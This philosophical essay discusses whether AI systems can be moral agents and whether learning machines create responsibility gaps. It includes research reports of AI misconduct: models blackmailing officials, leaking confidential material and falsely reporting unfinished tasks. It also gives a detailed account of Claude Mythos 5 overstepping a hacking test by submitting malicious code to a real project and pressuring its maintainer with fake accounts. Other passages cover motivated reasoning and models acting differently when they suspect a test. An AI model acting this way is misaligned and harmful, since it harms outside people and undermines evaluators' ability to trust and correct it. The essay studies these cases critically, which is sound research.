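But in every conversable company, it is conscious people who understand the reasons outsiders give. List answers that the company as a whole need only respond to reasons, by whatever means. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a responsible agent must have a consciousness of its own, but not to someone like Véliz, who could say that the company gets its moral understanding from its members and that a machine has nobody to get it from.

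### Whether designers fix what a machine wants

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that companies can be responsible and that responsibility does not require consciousness, but argues that machines lack control. He starts from Robert Kane's idea of covert nonconstraining control, in which a manipulator secretly gives a person beliefs and desires, and the person then does exactly what they want. If X only restricts Y's options, so that Y can harm only Z or W, Y may still be to blame for gladly picking one. But if X alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything except harming Z, the choice is not Y's own.

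According to Courtenage, designers determine what every machine seeks and how it chooses. Founders do the same for a company, but a company has members with wills of their own, who can give it aims its founders never considered. A machine has no such members. It may be able to rewrite its own code, but it will judge each revision by standards that came from the original design. Floridi and Sanders had called artificial agents free because they are non-deterministic and could have acted differently. Courtenage replies that a person who lets a die decide has chosen to obey the die, whereas a machine's designers made that choice for it.

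Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, reach a similar conclusion from Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on a person's history. They argue that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency usually requires would lack autonomy, because it was engineered.

The manipulation argument fits a program whose developers wrote down its goals and rules, but it fits a trained system less well. Kane's manipulator selects the victim's desires, but nobody selected the rule about blanks or would have wanted it. Courtenage says that a design has to control a machine, since otherwise its makers could not be sure it would achieve their goal. Developers often release trained systems without being sure of this. He also holds that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, which is how he keeps companies responsible. But designers' control over a trained system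 is not total either. A language model, for instance, owes much of its behaviour to text written by millions of people who had no part in designing it.

So the argument does not prove that every machine is exempt. But a system does not control a disposition just because nobody intended it. As with Himma's drugged man, it matters whether the agent could resist the disposition, not where it came from. The hospital's program cannot reconsider its rule about blanks, whether the rule came from a developer or from doctors' habits.

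To exclude all trained systems, Courtenage would have to show that none could ever reconsider what it had learned, but he does not claim this. He concedes that a "weak" design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. He imagines a robot whose makers ask it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and let it learn how. He does not know where the line between weak and strong designs would fall.

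### Deference and evolution

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, explains more exactly what a designed machine might lack. In his view, a moral agent must have intentional states such as beliefs, respond adequately to moral reasons, and be autonomous, but it need not be conscious. He argues that consciousness cannot be a condition because we competently judge which beings are moral agents without knowing which non-humans are conscious. This argument is not decisive, because people could recognise gold long before anybody knew the atomic structure that makes it gold. Gudmunsen discusses the objection that a concept can have conditions that are hard to verify, and replies by limiting his argument to non-humans, but the example of gold still seems to apply.

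Gudmunsen thinks that many artificial systems already have intentional states, because a state that plays the role of a belief is a belief. But he thinks they cannot respond to moral reasons and be autonomous at the same time. He imagines a Moral Decision Machine, which stores a large number of human moral decisions and applies them with discernment to new cases. It responds to moral reasons just as we do, but it always defers to the people whose decisions it stores, like someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so. The machine does not think for itself, so Gudmunsen denies that it is responsible for what it does.

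Some designed machines could escape this problem. On his account, an agent is autonomous only if no other agent is the causal source of its actions. The source could instead be chance or, more promisingly, evolution, so he proposes letting artificial organisms evolve in simulations. Bees already respond to some moral reasons, in his broad sense, though not adequately. Humans also have psychological capacities and moral concepts, and the concepts would be the hardest to reproduce, since no other species on Earth has evolved them.

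It is unclear why evolution would free a machine from its designer if training does not. Both processes automatically favour whatever does better by some standard, and in both a person sets the conditions and can adjust them. They seem to differ in how closely the designer aims at a particular result, which is a matter of degree. Gudmunsen recognises that designers would have to be very "hands off", and that supplying moral concepts directly might compromise the organisms' autonomy.

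### Acting wrongly and being responsible

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) agrees that machines could be moral agents without being conscious and that no existing machine is one. Semler distinguishes *deontic* moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from *responsible* moral agents, which can also be responsible for those actions. Floridi and Sanders drew a similar distinction, but Semler requires even deontic agents to act intentionally, which excludes the thermostat.

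Semler then examines large language models and reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards by trial and error, using two theories of mental states. For interpretivists, something has beliefs and desires if ascribing them makes good sense of its behaviour. Representationalists look for internal states that stand for things in the world. Semler concludes that existing systems have no mental states on either theory, so they cannot act intentionally and are not agents in the sense that morality requires. List, by contrast, thinks many AI systems are already intentional agents and lack only what would make them moral agents.

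The thesis also finds that existing systems have very little moral competence. Semler's article on consciousness divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks could get home quickly by a route on which he would injure a bystander. To respond to the moral reason, he has to notice that he would injure someone, count that as a reason against the route, and take the longer one because of it. The hospital's program would change a patient's score if his infection were worse, but it uses the infection only to predict survival, not as a reason to help him.

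Semler completed the thesis in January 2025, and later systems could overturn part of its conclusion. If interpretivism is true, a machine has beliefs as soon as ascribing them makes good enough sense of its behaviour. Better behaviour would matter less to a representationalist, who also needs to know how the machine works internally.

The thesis then argues that delegating moral decisions to existing systems, even accurate ones, is wrong because it replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. That seems too strict as a general rule. When a hospital draws lots between two patients with equal claims, a mere event settles who gets the bed, yet the draw can be fair because people chose to hold it and can explain why. Semler might reply that lots are suitable only where the reasons are evenly balanced. But managers who adopt a program because it saves more lives also act on a moral reason, even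 though they do so months before any patient arrives.

Semler adds that a non-conscious moral agent would still be unsuited to some roles. It might assign beds fairly and explain its decisions well, but it could not share a family's grief.

### Practices instead of properties

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe argue that much of this debate confuses different concepts of moral agency and has little practical use. They propose asking how far machines should take part in human practices that normally assume the participants are responsible moral agents, instead of asking which properties make something a moral agent.

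The hospital would then face several smaller questions. Should the program's assignments stand without anybody's approval? Should the dead man's family be able to demand reasons from it? Should an inquiry list it among those at fault? Asking these questions separately is better than seeking a single verdict on moral agency, because the answers can differ. The hospital might have good grounds for letting the program assign beds but none for letting it apologise.

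The machine's properties still matter to the answers, because the family's demand would be pointless unless the program could give the reasons it actually acted on. But whether a machine can do that is a narrower question than whether it has free will, and researchers can investigate it by experiment.

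## Whether current AI models respond to moral reasons

Experiments on language models have measured three abilities that are easy to confuse: giving the verdict most people accept, giving it for the right reasons, and acting on it while carrying out a task. Suppose someone asks a model whether the last hospital bed should go to a man who will die without it or to a woman who would recover anyway. Most people would choose the man. If the model chooses him only because the question mentions him first, and would still choose him with the prognoses swapped, it has no good reason for its answer. A model that chooses him for the right reason may still give the woman the bed when it runs the ward and its instructions reward short stays.

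Accounts of moral agency differ over which of these abilities it requires. Floridi and Sanders require none of them. Himma requires the first two, at least in clear cases, along with free choice. List requires judgement and control over one's actions, and Semler's account of responding to a moral reason covers all three abilities. Véliz would add that a moral agent must be able to feel. None of these accounts requires a moral agent to always do right, since people who knowingly do wrong are moral agents too.

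### Comparing verdicts

The simplest experiments compare a model's verdicts with people's. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12 dilemmas that 1,675 Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. Some questions required a yes or no answer, and others a rating from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral).

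Neither model consistently chose to save the most lives, though people often expect AI to do so. Both would take a hospital director's own son off a ventilator to save five other patients, as would 55.5% of the people. Neither would push a stranger off a footbridge to save five workers, and 63% of those who answered in Persian also refused. In another case, the director can save his son only by moving him to a hospital where he will fatally infect nurses. Both models strongly opposed the move, but 47% of the people would have made it. The models also differed on swerving into an elderly woman to spare a mother and her children, which Claude rated a 6 and ChatGPT a 3.

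The study compares a single answer from each model with the answers of hundreds of people, so it cannot show how stable the models' verdicts are. ChatGPT-5 made the same choice as ChatGPT-4 in 82% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same choice as 3.5 in 71%. The human answers came from one country and mostly from Muslims, so a model whose answers look typical in this sample might look unusual among Swedes. Agreement with people would not reveal the models' reasons either, because philosophers have written so much about the footbridge dilemma that a model could have learned both the usual answer and the usual explanation from its training text.

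### Values and norms

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (August 2026) argued in *Position* that this problem affects most of the field. They think current evaluations measure models' values but largely don't test whether models can apply moral norms. They define the value problem as predicting P(*j* | *q*, *π*), the distribution of judgements *j* that a population *π* would give on a moral question *q*. They define the norm problem as taking a moral theory *T* and producing a judgement and a justification *r* that validly derives the judgement from the principles of *T* and the morally relevant features of the case.

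A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other. If 70% of a town would give the last bed to the younger of two patients, a model that predicts 70% has solved the value problem without justifying that choice. Another model might correctly use Kant's principle to derive that a surgeon may not take a comatose patient's organs, yet be unable to predict how many people in the town agree.

According to Kierans and colleagues, researchers often confuse the two because psychology already has questionnaires about values. Many of these draw on Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into categories such as care and fairness. But someone who cares greatly about harm may be a utilitarian, or a Kantian who refuses to use one person merely as a means no matter how much harm that would prevent, so we can't predict a model's verdict from a high score for care. One study in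 their review found that models answered consistently within each of two such questionnaires, but that the values they endorsed in the abstract conflicted with their judgements of concrete violations.

Kierans and colleagues examined nine representative benchmarks. None combined a shared vocabulary for norms, a check of the model's reasoning, and a test of whether the model could pick out the morally relevant features on its own. The last omission seems the most serious, because test questions usually contain the relevant facts, whereas the hospital's developer failed to see that a blank in a file mattered.

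They propose that experts build datasets recording what each moral theory implies in particular cases. The datasets would be useful, but philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, so a high score would show only that a model applies some theory well. Most people have never derived a verdict from a theory, and Himma's standard does not require it. A model could also reach its verdict in some other way and write a valid derivation afterwards. A more direct test of its reasons is to check whether the verdict changes when one relevant fact is changed, such as a patient's prognosis, and stays the same when something irrelevant is changed, such as the order of the options.

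### Acting against a judgement

Researchers who want to study how a model acts often ask it what it would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model three questions about each dilemma: what is morally acceptable, what people would do and what the model itself would do. But even the answer to the last question ("Do you report?") is only a statement of intention.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) came closer to testing action, with 248 scenarios in which some pressure makes it tempting to break a moral norm. In one of them, Dana works in a hospital office and has to enter the average emergency wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, depends on getting it below 30. The model judges which option is right in one conversation and acts as Dana in another. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model,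 consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when acting as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

Reblitz-Richardson counts a gap when the model's usual choice violates the norm even though its stable judgement favoured something else. OLMo-3 showed a gap in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, and less often when the pressure was absent. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had a gap, but the study detected none in three other models. One of these, Tulu 3, starts from the same Llama-3.1 weights as Meta's model, so the difference between the two must come from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

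These are small models, and the "action" is a single letter. The two conditions also differed in a way unrelated to morality, since the model could reason before it judged but had to act immediately. People, too, are worse at living up to their principles when they have no time to think. When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reasoned about the stakes before acting, they chose the violation less often.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested some scenarios in which obeying a written rule harms an absent third party. Reasoning about the stakes still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule, and did the same to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. These results weaken the previous finding as evidence that the models respond to moral reasons, because these two may respond more to the fact that there is a rule than to the harm that rules are supposed to prevent.

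Larger models also behave badly when they have more freedom. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes experiments in which developers' models blackmailed officials or leaked confidential material to competitors. The models had scored well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement, and misbehaved only when they had autonomy and conflicting goals. The survey also covers a two-week laboratory trial in which some AI agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

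### The test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, as was then its normal practice, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

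*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the model's written reasoning. The model at first ruled out one method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table", but later wrote that "the consequences are genuine" and carried on.

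In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run from just before the model submitted the code, using a simulator in place of the internet so that nobody could get hurt. On long tasks, a model relies on a written summary of its earlier work. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

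With about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would do harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, while three other models did so in 0–13%.

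### Weakness of will or missing responsiveness

A person who sincerely says that something is wrong and then does it seems weak-willed. On Donald Davidson's account, a weak-willed person intentionally does one thing while believing that, all things considered, it would be better to do another. For example, a smoker might light up while thinking "I really shouldn't." Weak-willed people are still moral agents and are usually responsible for what they do, so it matters whether Mythos 5 was like them.

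One difference is that the judgement and the attack came from separate continuations of the same run. One continuation answered a question and the other went on with the task, so the one that attacked may never have made the judgement. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of the runs that included an attack. A doctor who would say, if asked, that somebody should chase up a missing blood result, but who never thinks of it all night, is careless rather than weak-willed.

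When Mythos 5 did consider the maintainer, it often concluded that this person was simulated. It argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours completing tasks, though they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect.

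This looks more like self-deception than like Davidson's smoker. It fits better with Richard Holton's view that weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily, often after one's judgement has conveniently shifted. A model that rules out real-world harm and later reasons its way to an attack has done something similar. But a resolution is supposed to hold against later temptation, and a sentence in a model's reasoning may never have had that function.

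Aristotle remarked that people overcome by passion can say the right things, just as a drunk can recite the verses of Empedocles, and that this does not prove they know what they are saying. Similarly, the correct answer Mythos 5 gave to a direct question is weak evidence of what guided it during the task.

Fischer and Ravizza's account of control does not depend on the label. They distinguish recognising reasons from reacting to them, and set a lower standard for reacting. A responsible person must recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, but it is enough that *some* sufficient reason to do otherwise would move them, so a weak-willed person can still be responsible. Mythos 5 did react to the explicit prohibition, which cut its attacks from every run to three in 25. But this was a reaction to an instruction, after 16 pieces of information about a real person had made no difference.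 That is better evidence of obedience than of concern for the maintainer, and it resembles the pull towards written rules that Reblitz-Richardson found in much smaller models.

A model's reasons for not attacking can also help show whether it responds to moral reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of this kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did, but their reasoning differed. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected practical obstacles, which is not a response to a moral reason.

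Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the moral reason when asked about it, but the reason had little influence on what it did during a long task. Its responsiveness to moral reasons was inconsistent, though greater than that of the hospital's program and less than we expect of a weak-willed adult. An adult who says on Monday that stealing is wrong and steals on Tuesday can remember both days and be ashamed, whereas the continuation of Mythos 5 that answered correctly had no influence over the one that attacked.

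### When a model suspects a test

Opus 5.5's clean record is weaker evidence because the model often raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, while the later Anthropic models, which behaved much better, did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests.

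Suppose a hospital doctor checks every file carefully whenever an inspector is on the ward. She is responding to a reason, but that reason is the inspector's presence, so her record on those days is weak evidence of how she works on others. The same applies to a model that suspects it is being tested, and the loss of evidence can be large. Suppose a model behaves well in 100 independent tests without suspecting any of them. If it misbehaved 3% of the time in such situations, it would have only about a 5% chance of a clean record (0.97<sup>100</sup>), so we can be fairly confident that its true rate is lower. But if it suspected 90 of the tests, only ten are left as evidence of what it does when it suspects nothing, and a model that misbehaved 26% of the time would also have about a 5% chance of passing all ten (0.74<sup>10</sup>). Even those ten may be unrepresentative, because something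 about them made them harder to recognise as tests.

A model that suspects its whole environment is fake can look worse than it is, because it may do things it would never do to a real person. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, although the attacks were still outside its task.

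However, this does not justify dismissing bad behaviour. Mythos 5's reasoning also described the maintainer as simulated, but the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in tests as important evidence even when the model's output includes the claim that nothing is at stake.

Sometimes a model has better grounds for believing that its targets aren't real. Anthropic has reported four other incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Under the knowledge condition, a person in that position would have at least a partial excuse, depending on how obvious it became that the targets were real.

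### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, made public in 2026, describes the character and conduct the company hopes to produce by training. It calls for all three abilities. Anthropic wants Claude to be good and wise, and cares more about its ability to act well in particular situations than about its skill in moral theory. The document relies mostly on judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. But Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical views, because training is imperfect and may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing.

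Under the constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it is being tested, avoid motivated reasoning towards conclusions that would let it finish a task, and be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal. Mythos 5 did almost exactly what this guidance is meant to prevent, so a developer's description of its model's ethics shows what the developer wants but is not evidence of what it has achieved. After the incident, Anthropic said that its models' conduct remains "a critical part" of how it intends to ensure that they behave responsibly (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

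The constitution divides responsibility among several parties. Companies that build products on Claude take on responsibility for its appropriate use in those products when they accept Anthropic's policies. A user who lies to Claude to get its help takes on part of the responsibility for any resulting harm. Claude keeps responsibility for its own conduct even when it is one part of a larger system. Anthropic accepts full responsibility for its own actions in creating Claude.

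The statement about Claude is best read as assigning it a role, in Hart's sense. An employer can give a new employee duties by writing them down, but this does not give the employee the capacity to understand those duties or to be at fault for neglecting them. Anthropic's statement about itself is easier to apply, because few people doubt that a company's managers can answer for what they chose to train and release. It is also narrower than it may sound, since Anthropic can accept responsibility for creating Claude without accepting it for everything Claude does.

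## The argument that automated decisions leave no one responsible

Anthropic accepts responsibility for creating Claude, but that doesn't settle who is responsible when Claude does something nobody intended or expected. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine can learn, there may be no one who is responsible for such actions.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The manual describes what a machine will do, and so transfers control, and responsibility with it, from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. No manual can fully describe a machine that changes its own rules while it works. Matthias's argument, which covers both moral and legal responsibility, runs roughly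 as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of learning machines can control or foresee some of what those machines do.
3. Therefore, neither the makers nor the users are responsible for those outcomes.
4. The machines are not responsible for them either.
5. Therefore, no one is responsible for them.

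Matthias mostly defends the claim about control and foresight, and says little about whether machines could be responsible. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct an error, but a neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error after installation, so they have to make mistakes to improve. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait.

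Another example fits the argument less well. A program diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias excuses the programmer for the false alarms if everybody knew the program's limits beforehand. But if everybody expected these errors, the programmer can't be excused on the ground that nobody could foresee them. The programmer's defence is instead that a false alarm is better than a missed cancer.

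In a note about the lift, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* it without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. It may not be so different, because a company that knowingly risks other people's safety is arguably responsible for the resulting harm as well as for taking the risk.

Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. A technician steering a vehicle on Mars waits 20 minutes for a signal to arrive, and if the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. He worries about learning machines because he expects such cases to become common and thinks we cannot do without the machines.

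### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used a similar argument to conclude that deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The system has not misidentified them, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI system does it.

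Sparrow first considers the programmers. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on the responsibility by using it. If the weapon learns from experience, it can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

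The commanding officer is a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow agrees that the comparison with artillery fits the weapons of 2007, but not weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer's orders would influence what those weapons do without determining it.

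The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that a responsible agent must be punishable, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot's suffering mattered enough that we would owe it something if we punished it by mistake. Losing such a robot in battle would be as bad as losing a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots instead of people.

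Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to be responsible for what they do. This comparison works against him, because most people would blame an officer who gives a gun to a child who then kills civilians. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the same example to argue that somebody is responsible. Sparrow would object that the officer did not control the child, but the officer did control whether the child had a gun. Parents, by contrast, do not choose whether their grown-up children will be free to act. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and places responsibility within the military chain of command.

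Sparrow also relies on the claim that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. This is false, because officers are responsible for what their soldiers do under orders, even though the soldiers choose to obey.

### From "no one is responsible" to "the use is wrong"

Sparrow's argument that autonomous weapons are impermissible also requires the premise that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He gives two reasons for this premise. The first is that an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The second is that war crimes will increase if nobody can be prosecuted for them. He makes an exception for accidents, so he condemns only weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

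Suppose that human crews would unlawfully kill 20 civilians in a campaign, with someone to blame for every death, while autonomous weapons would kill four, with no one to blame. Sparrow's principle favours using the human crews. The civilians would surely disagree, and the argument about preventing war crimes supports their view.

The argument about respect is stronger, because respect is not only a matter of numbers. But the officer who chose the weapon can give the relatives the answer they are owed without being guilty of anything, by telling them what she knew about the weapon and why she used it there. If she has no good reasons to give, she was reckless and is to blame. So the mere absence of a culprit does not make the use wrong. That depends on whether the people who chose the weapon can justify their choice.

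*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a related argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Society accepts that bridges occasionally collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller would also accept blameless failures of AI, if the overall risk and the risk to each person are as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this begs the question, because it is unclear what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour depends on manufacturers, programmers and users together. They are right that we need such a standard. But until we have one, it is uncertain whether anyone was careless, and that uncertainty does not show that nobody is responsible.

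Sparrow concedes that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while, though he expects combat to become too fast for it. He adds that a version of the problem arises even when a human gives the order, if that person depends on information from an AI system. The staff who planned the Minab strike may have depended on Maven in this way, but people could have checked the school's reportedly outdated classification, so the strike is a poor example of a responsibility gap.

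### Kinds of gap

People easily confuse cases in which nobody is responsible with cases in which the responsible people are hard to identify. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. One man had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the ship had design faults as well. Several people were responsible, but it is hard to say how much blame each deserves, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

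Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems, which can arise in a large bureaucracy even without a learning machine.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The developer, the managers and the doctor all have excuses |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | The doctor cannot tell the family why the man's score was low |
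| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | An inquiry asks how the program works and the company refuses to disclose it |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Nobody at the company thinks it is their job to look for patients whom the program misjudges |

Matthias was concerned with culpability, but gaps in public accountability have a different cause. The officials who used to decide cases met the citizens affected. Now programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, make many of the important choices. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks, who describes contractors that could not or would not explain errors in the software some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

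Active responsibility can fail in two ways. A manager may sincerely believe that reducing the harm her product does is not her job. Or someone may know their duty but be unable to fulfil it or to resist pressure from above, like a soldier with a new weapon and too little training.

These gaps do not always occur together. A gap in active responsibility often prevents a gap in culpability, because if somebody at the company should have looked for misjudged patients and did not, that person can be blamed. Finding someone to blame also does not close a gap in moral accountability. The managers may deserve blame for buying a program that nobody can explain, but the family will still not know why the man's score was low.

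Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, identified another problem, which depends on what people want after a serious harm:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for somebody who deserves punishment.
2. As people use more robots, robots will cause more serious harm.
3. Often neither the robots nor the people who made them will deserve punishment.
4. Therefore, people will often look for somebody to punish when nobody deserves it.

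Danaher supports the first premise with experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules even when they lose out by doing so, and others in which people care more about what an offender deserves than about deterrence. He thinks compensation is an easier problem, because the law can make a company pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund can pay, even when no one deserves punishment.

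Danaher thinks this kind of punishment requires that the person intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent. So there can be a retribution gap even when somebody is to blame. A developer who carelessly skipped a check deserves criticism but probably not prison, and the victim's family may want more than criticism. Danaher adds that large teams build robots, so each member may have only a small share of the blame. But blame is often small compared with the harm, as when a driver glances away from the road for a second and kills somebody.

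Danaher considers whether people might simply blame the robot, as Basil Fawlty in the BBC comedy *Fawlty Towers* thrashes his car with a branch when it breaks down. This might satisfy some people, but it would give companies a reason to design robots that attract blame. He also worries about scapegoats. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for crimes his troops had committed, although he allegedly did not know about them.

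Danaher recognises that someone can believe in retribution without thinking anything is missing, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries that people will punish the wrong person or lose trust in the courts. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the intuitions behind the desire to punish. If those intuitions are unreliable, we should try to change that desire instead of finding someone to punish.

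### Denials that there is a gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility to a person, there is no gap. If we cannot, and a machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then nobody is, so the demand for someone to blame is mistaken and there is still no gap.

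The second half of the dilemma is right about blame. When a court rules that a death was accidental, there is no murderer left to find. But something other than blame may still be missing, such as an explanation for the family. Tigard and Danaher also disagree less than their titles suggest. They can agree that people sometimes want punishment when nobody deserves it, and differ only over whether to call that a gap.

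Tigard holds that responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies, and that it may be appropriate to attribute some kinds of responsibility to machines. List's comparison between AI systems and companies could also be used to argue that machines can be responsible, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim that machines cannot be punished. These replies might succeed for future machines, but the hospital's program cannot answer for the man's death.

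*Find the Gap* instead disputes the premise about control and knowledge. People routinely lack full control and knowledge, yet we hold them responsible, so these conditions cannot be as strict as Matthias's argument requires. *Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that our practices are flexible, but says he does not explain what justifies them. It borrows an explanation from Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. For example, a developer who has to answer for one missing blood result will probably check for missing results next time.

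Some justification of this sort is necessary, because a practice that is only flexible could be stretched to blame someone who had nothing to do with the decision. But this justification faces the same difficulty as Smart's theory of blame, because blaming someone can improve their future conduct even if they did nothing wrong.

### Foreseeing a type of error

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a person can be responsible for a harm without having control at the moment it happens. Suppose a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She did not know when the seizure would come and could not steer during it, but she knew it might happen and chose to drive. The owner of a self-driving car is in a similar position. He cannot predict when the car might hit a cyclist, or which one, but he can foresee that it might happen, and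 if he has not thought about this, he should have.

The same distinction applies to AI agents. Perhaps nobody at AISI could have predicted that Claude Mythos 5 would create fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. But anyone who tests a model's hacking ability while it has an open internet connection can foresee that it might attack something outside the test.

Matthias had considered statistical knowledge and argued that it does not help us to assign responsibility. Even if we know that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, he says, this does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. But responsibility does not require a guarantee, and the driver with epilepsy knew only probabilities.

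However, foreseeing a type of harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. Surgeons know that a few patients die under anaesthetic, and careful drivers know that a child might run into the road. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* claims that people who take a risk accept responsibility for it. This is plausible if it means they must answer for the risk and perhaps pay for the damage. But they deserve blame only if the risk was unreasonable. Driving was an unreasonable risk for the woman with epilepsy if she could have taken a bus.

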